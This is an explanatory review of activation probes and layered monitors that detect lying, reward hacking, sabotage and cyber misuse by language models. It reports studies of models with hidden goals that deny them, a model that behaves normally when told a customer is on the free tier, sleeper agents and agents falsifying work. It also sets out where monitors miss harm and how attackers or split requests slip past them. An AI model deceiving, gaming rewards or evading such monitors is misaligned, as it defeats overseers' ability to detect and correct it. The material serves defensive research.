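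von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared the character's false answers with the ordinary assistant's true ones. The system prompt differed too, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. In a second test, they placed both answers after the character's system prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. For example, an instruction told the model to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer "(13)" to "[11]".

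The table shows AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for four of the earlier probes and the researchers' own probe. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Different system prompts | Same character's prompt | True answer disobeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
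| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same kind of facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

For the researchers' probe, in the last row, some training prompts ordered the model to give a wrong answer, and the data included both the wrong answer and the right one, so answering truthfully meant disobeying. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since they designed the data to separate truth from obedience. The 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no such characters. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

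The definition of a lie also matters. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model playing a flat-earther as lying when it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant, because role-play can still mislead a user. Parrack and colleagues count flagged role-play as a false alarm. Developers have to choose a definition before they label data, and a probe built for one will look faulty under the other.

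### Lies and cheating by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the question of intent by targeting statements that the model believes to be false. In most of their training examples, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an honest or a deceptive answer, and the model replies "Yes" or "No". The reply is a lie if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after an honest one, so every topic and kind of story can appear in both classes. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the earlier deception nor the word "No" predicts a lie by itself. The reply is a lie when exactly one of them is present, and a linear probe cannot build that pattern from two separate features.

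When testing the probes on agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the difference between the scores after "No" and after "Yes". If a linear probe only added up signs of deception and the word "No", this difference would be the same for every conversation (apart from any distortion from converting scores to probabilities). Yet on most of the larger models, linear probes detected secret sabotage about as well as much more complex probes did, so these models had probably already combined the reply with what came before it.

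This is better evidence of lie detection than the instruction pairs provide, but it is limited. On eight models with hidden goals, the most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Comparing the model's own scores for admitting and denying a lie did about as well, at 0.913. One of these models secretly steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied it. The probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt said that the customer was on the free tier, the model behaved normally and the probe caught only 2% of its denials, so an auditor who spoke to the model only in that setting would miss the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free customers may "believe" it has no such goal.

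Awareness of being tested is also hard to rule out. The lies and honest statements in the training data come from similar artificial settings, so this awareness should not predict which statements are lies. It could still shift the probe's scores in real use, where Hollinsworth and colleagues expect false alarms to be a challenge.

*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for agents that falsify their work. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read their transcripts, so the probe could detect signs of falsification in the text but not a Gemini model's unexpressed intention.

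Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. The researchers found a direction for it by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They report that their probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning.

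To check what the direction meant, they looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage described processors designed to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. The direction evidently responds to more than details of code. But the model was only reading about cheating in both cases, so this check does not show whether the direction tracks the act or the topic.

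Awareness of being tested is even more closely entangled with reward hacking. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes models that recognise an evaluation and reason about hidden tests. A probe trained on such runs might flag a model that suspects a test but solves the task honestly. Researchers could check this by comparing the probe's scores on honest and dishonest runs in which the model mentions the hidden tests equally often.

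### Searching for knowledge without labels

If labels cause the confusion, doing without them might seem a solution. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and training minimises

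(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

A perfect truth probe has a loss of zero, but other probes can too. Suppose each question mentions what the user thinks. A probe that detects agreement with the user gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the user thinks "Yes", and the reverse when the user thinks "No". Its loss is also zero, even if the user is always wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). In one experiment, they added one of two random words to each prompt, and the method tended to detect which word was present instead of the answer.

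When several solutions fit, training tends to find the most prominent feature. A related method explicitly chooses the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most, called the first principal component. If these differences have a variance of 9 along the direction for agreement with the user and 1 along a perpendicular direction for truth, the method returns only the agreement direction, however clearly the activations also represent truth.

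Sometimes the most prominent feature in a model's activations is the one researchers want to detect. In the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied, the first principal component on coding questions in some cases tracked whether the model was about to misbehave. The best of 1,000 random directions detected this with an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from pairs of answers to factual questions unrelated to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The misbehaviour was planted, though, which may have made it unusually prominent.

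The Alignment Research Center described a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Suppose a model guards a diamond and can tell that a thief has put a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the footage would say the diamond is safe. If people label the training examples, a probe may learn what a person would believe instead of what the model has worked out. In the secret-bit game, researchers could separate two such concepts by adding conversations with rivals. Here, people would mislabel the examples needed to separate the concepts, because those examples fool them.

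Some evidence suggests that probes often find the model's knowledge anyway. Mallen and colleagues (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared, and probes on the middle layers usually still recovered the correct answer. But the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could check what the probes recovered. Harm labels can contain reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers label a disguised tax-evasion scheme as harmless, training pushes the probe towards detecting what looks harmful to a reviewer, even if the backbone represents the scheme as tax evasion.

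### What the remedies need from the backbone

Contrast pairs cancel whatever the two texts share, so they isolate the target only if it differs within each pair while the concepts that usually accompany it stay the same. The orders to answer falsely worked because they separated obedience from truth. To separate harm from refusal, developers of a harm probe could add harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. A linear probe still works only if the activations already contain the target or features that add up to it. Developers also need labelled examples of the difficult cases, which they may not have for a deceptive model that nobody has caught.

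A nonlinear probe depends less on the backbone than a linear probe does, because it can do more than add features together. But it cannot separate two concepts whose labels are identical in training, because both fit the data equally well. When the labels did distinguish the concepts, the benefit of using a nonlinear probe varied. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, a probe with a hidden layer had the same AUROC as a linear probe at the end of the request, although it caught 36% of harmful requests and the linear probe caught 31%. On Kimi K3, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probes detected sabotage with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for linear probes.

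A sparse autoencoder can help only if the backbone represents the concept and the autoencoder gives it a recognisable component. Inspecting the components may then reveal that a supposed "deception" signal is really "fiction" or "formatting", as it did for the bioweapons classifier. However, nothing in particular leads an autoencoder to find the concept that a safety policy needs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried probes on autoencoder components. According to Bajwa and Poesio, ordinary logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive replies from unrelated conversations.

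In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) instead break a harm into simpler parts they call cognitive elements, such as making a threat, handling a payment or telling someone to click a link. For each element, they collect short example texts and ask the model to think about the element while revising the texts. They record attention activations from several layers as the model writes, and train one classifier to detect all the elements. A person then combines the elements in a logical rule. For example, a rule against phishing fires if the model is creating content and also telling someone to click, grant access or give personal information.

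This works even if the backbone has no concept of phishing, because the rule supplies it. Rules can also express mismatches such as "A or B, but not both", which a linear probe on the two features cannot. People can read the rule, see which element caused an alarm, and change the rule without retraining the classifier. But the classifier must be able to detect each element in the activations.

The elements can also be entangled. Asking a model to think about threats may train the classifier to detect the topic of threats, so that it flags a novelist or a victim who describes a threat. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of real cases and wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires both catches about 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.25% of harmless conversations. If both respond to the same irrelevant feature, the false-positive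 rate can be as high as 5%. The rule can also be too broad. A shop's newsletter that asks customers to click a link satisfies the phishing rule even when every element detector is right.

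## What deployed monitors catch and how their gaps are covered

To build the activation monitors they have described, AI companies write a policy, have a language model label conversations against it, and train a probe on the labeled conversations. They then send the conversations that the probe flags to slower, more capable reviewers. Unlike GAVEL, these monitors do not define a harm by combining parts with rules.

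### What the companies run

Anthropic's researchers turned to probes because screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the main model's own activations could be used for screening instead. The researchers trained linear probes on about 70,000 prompts, half harmless and half seeking information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the prompts from a list of permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers disguised some of them with ciphers, other languages or jailbreak templates.

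A probe that averages over a long prompt can miss a short dangerous passage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored each token separately and kept a running average,

m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. The highest value of m_t is the score of the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is only 0.06, but the running average reaches 0.90 by the tenth dangerous token.

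The test prompts included unfamiliar disguises and attacks that had worked on another Claude model. On these, the running-average probe, which cost about 0.1% as much to run as the main model, performed between two separately trained classifiers that cost about 2% and 9%. A probe on the plain average did worse than the smallest classifier, which cost 0.6%. A classifier made by retraining the main model's last layer cost about 4% and matched a separate classifier that cost 25%. These cost figures are illustrative because Anthropic does not disclose its true costs.

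*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic system. A classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so it can flag many exchanges without annoying users. This cut computation by a factor of 5.4 while keeping similar robustness. To reduce computation further, the researchers trained linear probes, and found that combining a probe with a separate classifier improved detection. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run systems that start with a probe, according to the research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

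*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its reply. The best probes had about the same error rate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had when prompted to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This was a fairly demanding comparison because the test data differed in kind from the training data. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained a problem.

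OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring of its own agents. Above them are a model that reviews conversations, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. The probes score every token the monitored model produces and escalate worrying signals, according to the commentary *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*. Makelov and colleagues described OpenAI's activation classifiers in more detail in November 2026.

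Alfano and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection AI, compared the design of these probes with their own:

| Probe | Processing of each token | How the tokens are combined | What each label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Running average | One turn |
| Google | Small neural network | Weighted averages over short windows, then the highest | Whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Weighted average with decay | One turn |
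| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Running memory | Part of a turn |

Only Anthropic's probe is linear, so the success of the other three is weaker evidence that the backbone had already computed the harm.

### Reflection AI's cyber probe

Reflection AI built its probe for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. For each token, the probe compresses 5,120 activations from one layer into 64 nonlinear features and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers. Its score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

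The training data consists of 52,387 conversations, mostly long ones in which an AI agent uses software tools. They came from real use, data vendors and an automated attacker that tried to get agents to do harmful things. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and worked through a fixed set of branching questions about Reflection AI's cybersecurity policy for each chunk. When an answer was unclear, the model could follow both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch it followed led to the same verdict. This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks, of which 233,735 were harmful.

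Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with several text monitors, including Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from Moonshot AI. They gave Kimi K3 the policy and asked it to score one chunk at a time, with the preceding conversation as context. The probe and Kimi K3 both used thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

| Test | Reflection AI's probe | Kimi K3 |
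|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's higher false-positive rate does not fully explain its large lead on chunks. Alfano and colleagues computed an AUROC restricted to false-positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781. But the lead almost disappears for whole conversations, because a monitor needs to flag only one chunk to catch a conversation.

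Part of the probe's lead over Kimi K3 probably comes from the labels. The same procedure labelled the training and test data, and the probe was trained on a million of those labels, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy. Alfano and colleagues point out that a probe can beat a text monitor that makes a single call but still not beat the more elaborate process that produced the probe's labels.

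In one test conversation, a user presented destroying a company's billing records as routine clean-up after the company stopped using a service. The probe flagged both the request to overwrite the database and the agent's attempt to do so. Kimi K3 scored them 55 and 50 out of 100, below its thresholds of 63 and 73.

The text monitors did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates. Alfano and colleagues tested them on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity. The probe's restricted AUROC was 0.867, and the three text monitors scored between 0.877 and 0.893. The probe had trained mostly on long agent conversations, and it seems to lose some of its advantage on short requests because they differ from that training data. The text monitors also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary coding sessions, though they scored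 whole sessions while the probe checked every token.

An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 15,507 attempts to misuse Beam, and 1,282 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks with the probe, which flagged all but 87. This lowered the share of all attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. People who know about a monitor and try to evade it will probably succeed more often than such figures suggest.

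An alarm may be too late if it comes after the harmful action. The first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, and after it in 795. The other 168 triggered no alarm.

### What a million labels suggest

A probe that only had to locate a concept the model already represents should need few labels. Reflection AI's probe was still improving at a million labels, which suggests that it was learning a good deal from the labels themselves.

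The source of the labels also made a large difference. The probe's restricted AUROC on conversations from real use and vendors was 0.698 when it trained on about 325,000 chunks from the automated attacker alone, and 0.836 when it trained on about 316,000 chunks from all the sources. A probe that had found a general concept of cyber misuse in Beam should have depended less on where its training examples came from.

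The labels contained enough information to teach the probe something new. With 22% of chunks harmful, each label carries at most 0.77 bits, so the full set carries at most about 800,000 bits, or 2.3 for each of the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters. The rank-1 adapter that Oldfield and colleagues trained had less than 0.01 bits per parameter. However, the probe may have learned much less from the labels than this limit allows.

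A probe might also need many labels, even if the backbone represents the harm well, partly because Reflection AI's policy is complicated. The text monitors' version contains 42 detailed questions. For example, scanning a network is acceptable for defence but not for an attack. Beam may clearly represent "this is an attack on someone else's network", but there is no reason to expect it to represent the exact boundary its developer chose, so the probe has to learn that boundary from labels.

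Many of the labels help the probe locate harm within a conversation rather than detect whether the conversation contains any. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either a label for each chunk or a single label for each conversation, which reduces the number of labels about twentyfold. In a typical comparison, switching to conversation labels lowered the restricted AUROC for harmful requests from 0.900 to 0.641, but raised it slightly for whole conversations, from 0.947 to 0.958. About 52,000 labels were therefore enough to train a probe to recognise that a conversation contained harm somewhere.

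Mistakes in the labels may also increase the number needed. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% of chunks in harmless conversations. The researchers inspected the flagged chunks in harmful conversations, and many seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. This is some evidence that the probe had learned more than how to reproduce the labelling model's judgments. But the probe's memory could also have kept its score high after an earlier harmful request, whatever the next chunk contained.

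Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking with a much smaller and simpler set of examples, so such a set can sometimes be enough. But Goodfire was not trying to reproduce a detailed policy or mark exactly where the harm began, so its result does not mean that models represent cheating better than cyber misuse.

A learning curve for one backbone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Alfano and colleagues could train the same probe on a version of Beam with random weights, or on a much weaker model, and compare the curves. If the probe were far less accurate on those models than on Beam after training on the same million labels, Beam would be supplying much of what the probe used. Training the probe without any examples of one attack technique, then testing it on that technique, would show whether it had learned anything more general than its examples. Testing a linear probe would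 also help, because all six designs in the main comparison compute their own nonlinear features.

### Long conversations, new versions and larger models

Google's researchers found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Training on long inputs would have cost over ten times as much, so they changed how the probe combines tokens. An ordinary attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole input, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token, which prevents thousands of harmless tokens from diluting a short harmful passage.

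Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. If each stretch of 1,000 tokens in a harmless conversation had an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, a conversation of 200,000 tokens would raise one 18% of the time. A threshold set on short conversations could therefore be far too low for long ones. Google's researchers concluded that a probe needs varied training data as well as the new design to work across different kinds of input.

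Reflection AI trained directly on long conversations, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. Detection still declined for both the probes and the text monitors as more text came before a chunk. Length may not be the only cause, because long conversations also differ in content, and only 29 test conversations had chunks preceded by more than 128,000 tokens.

Updating the backbone can also make an old probe miss harms that the model still represents. Suppose a harmful text has the activations (2, 0), and a probe with weights (1, 0) raises an alarm when its score exceeds 1.5. After an update, the model might represent the same harm just as strongly but in a direction 60° away, giving the activations (1, 1.73). The old probe's score would drop from 2 to 1, so it would miss the text, although a new probe could detect it as well as before.

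There is little published evidence on how quickly deployed probes become outdated in this way. The harm direction that Messenger measured in Llama was largely unchanged in DarkIdol, so some retraining does little damage. But there is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch to use the same directions. Alfano and colleagues describe their probe as specific to one model and one policy.

Developers can reuse most of the labels because they describe conversations, not activations. Reflection AI ran other models' conversations through Beam to obtain Beam's activations for them. A probe trained only on conversations by DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897 on Beam's own conversations, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on Beam's. After an update, developers could run their old conversations through the new model, train a new probe and set a new threshold. They would still need some new examples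 if the new model could do harmful things that the old one could not.

Larger backbones may give better monitors, but the evidence is mixed. The strongest evidence for a benefit comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who built classifiers by retraining only the last layers of their largest model. These classifiers had about the same loss as much smaller models on new examples of the familiar kind, but did far better on unfamiliar disguises and attacks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features from the larger model generalise better. However, these classifiers were not probes, and Wang and colleagues found that probes on their largest models did no better on unfamiliar harmful requests than probes on smaller ones. A flawed training set may hide the benefit of a better backbone, because the probe learns the wrong cue whichever backbone it uses.

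### Asking the backbone a question

A backbone may fail to compute a concept simply because its reply does not depend on the concept. Developers can change this by adding a question after the conversation, such as whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm. The model processes the question with access to everything it stored about the conversation, and a probe reads the activations at the question's last token. The model has to process the extra tokens, but not the conversation again.

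In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing recommend this method, which they call prompted probing, for developers who can spare the extra computation. They found that it needed fewer labels than other methods and generalised well. For those who can't, they found that probes on the components of a sparse autoencoder did better than probes on the raw activations.

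Cunningham and colleagues had less success using a question. Their question included a warning that harmful content might be hidden in fiction or behind code words, and it added about 3% to the compute needed to run the model. The probe performed about as well as the running-average probe, which needed a small fraction of that extra compute. The results may differ because the two studies used different numbers of labels. Describing the concept in a question helps most when there are few labelled examples. With 70,000 labelled prompts, a probe could learn much of the same information from the data without the question.

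A developer can also have the model assess a conversation itself instead of using a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that does this at Anthropic. After each reply, the system prompts Claude with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. The conversation is already in the model's memory, so the assessment adds only the instruction and a few words of output.

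At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they do not include harm that both missed, and some disagreements may be the stronger classifier's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods did not identify. This is probably the best published evidence that a model can supply a concept that a company's trained monitors lack. As with the low-rank readers, Claude may have computed the concept only when asked, but that hardly matters to an operator who runs the assessment on every conversation.

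Self-assessment should improve as models do, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. For the same reason, the assessment shares the model's weaknesses. If Claude helps with a disguised scheme because it misunderstands the chemistry, asking it whether the conversation was safe will not give it the knowledge it lacked.

### Cascades

Running a strong classifier on every conversation is expensive, so companies use cheap monitors to choose which conversations it should check. Google's researchers set two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

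- If s ≤ τ₁, the system accepts the request.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, a language model decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the system treats the request as an attack.

If the probe costs C₁ per request and passes a fraction f of requests to a language model that costs C₂ per request, monitoring costs an average of C₁ + f·C₂ per request. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the monitoring language model costs as much as the main model, and f = 8%, monitoring adds 8.1% to the cost of running the service.

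Google's system had a lower error rate when it sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash than with the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. A version that cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash also outperformed it. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost of their strongest classifier more than tenfold with no significant loss in performance.

Adding a weaker monitor to a stronger one can improve the results. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and a strong classifier wrongly flags 100 of the harmless requests and catches 95 of the harmful ones. A probe placed before the classifier passes on 10% of harmless requests and 99% of harmful ones. If the two make unrelated mistakes, false alarms fall from 100 to about 10, while harmful requests caught fall only from 95 to about 94. But there could still be 100 false alarms if both wrongly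 flag the same harmless requests.

In this arrangement, a harmful request with a low probe score never reaches the strong classifier. If the probe forwards 95% of harmful requests, the cascade can catch at most 95%, however good the classifier is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines the scores of a probe and a separate classifier, which avoids this limit when both run on the same traffic. For example, a request that scores 0.2 on the probe and 0.9 on the classifier averages 0.55 and may still raise an alarm. However, the classifier then has to run on every request.

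### Which layers close which gaps

A monitor can miss a harm because of a problem with the input, the backbone, the probe or the labels, and no single layer of defense fixes all four.

Asking the backbone a question can help when it has the facts and could compute the concept, but its task didn't require it to. A question can also help when the backbone represents only the ingredients, because the question can include the rule for combining them. For example, a customer-service model might have computed "lottery" and "children's page" separately, and could apply the website's rule about adverts once the rule was stated. But Oldfield and colleagues found that the original activations add little if a capable model can reread the transcript, so a separate text monitor could often do the same job.

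A separate monitor is the better choice when the backbone lacks the necessary knowledge, for example because developers filtered it out of the training data. A separate monitor can also correct a probe's errors on entangled concepts, if it does not confuse the same ones. For example, if a probe mistakes a mention of an emergency exit for an emergency, a language model that reads the message can correct the error. A second probe trained on the same labels would probably make the same mistake.

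None of these monitors can recover facts that the conversation doesn't contain. For example, someone planning an attack on a bank might ask one harmless-looking question in each of fifty conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse spread across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it serves business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep, and that the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Combining requests can reveal a pattern, but it cannot establish whether the person has permission to test the bank's systems. That requires an outside record, which an investigative agent or a human reviewer might be able to check.

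Developers can add a sentence about an unlabelled harm to a text monitor's instructions, whereas a fixed probe needs new examples and new training. Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that accept such instructions too. Developers could also use parts of the model that already respond to a harm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use individual neurons as detectors, selecting each neuron by the texts that activate it and by what it adds to the model's output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but less well than classifiers trained on labels. They could serve as a stopgap while developers collect examples.

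However, someone has to think of a harm before they can describe it in an instruction or look for its neurons. Self-assessment comes closest to removing that requirement, because a general question about safety doesn't have to list every harm. It would lose much of this advantage if it ran only on conversations that a probe had flagged, since a probe trained on fraud and cyberattacks may give an unfamiliar harm a low score.

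Companies can also check a sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged. OpenAI says its evaluations of its monitoring include audits of current internal traffic, along with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. However, random samples are likely to miss rare harms. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.
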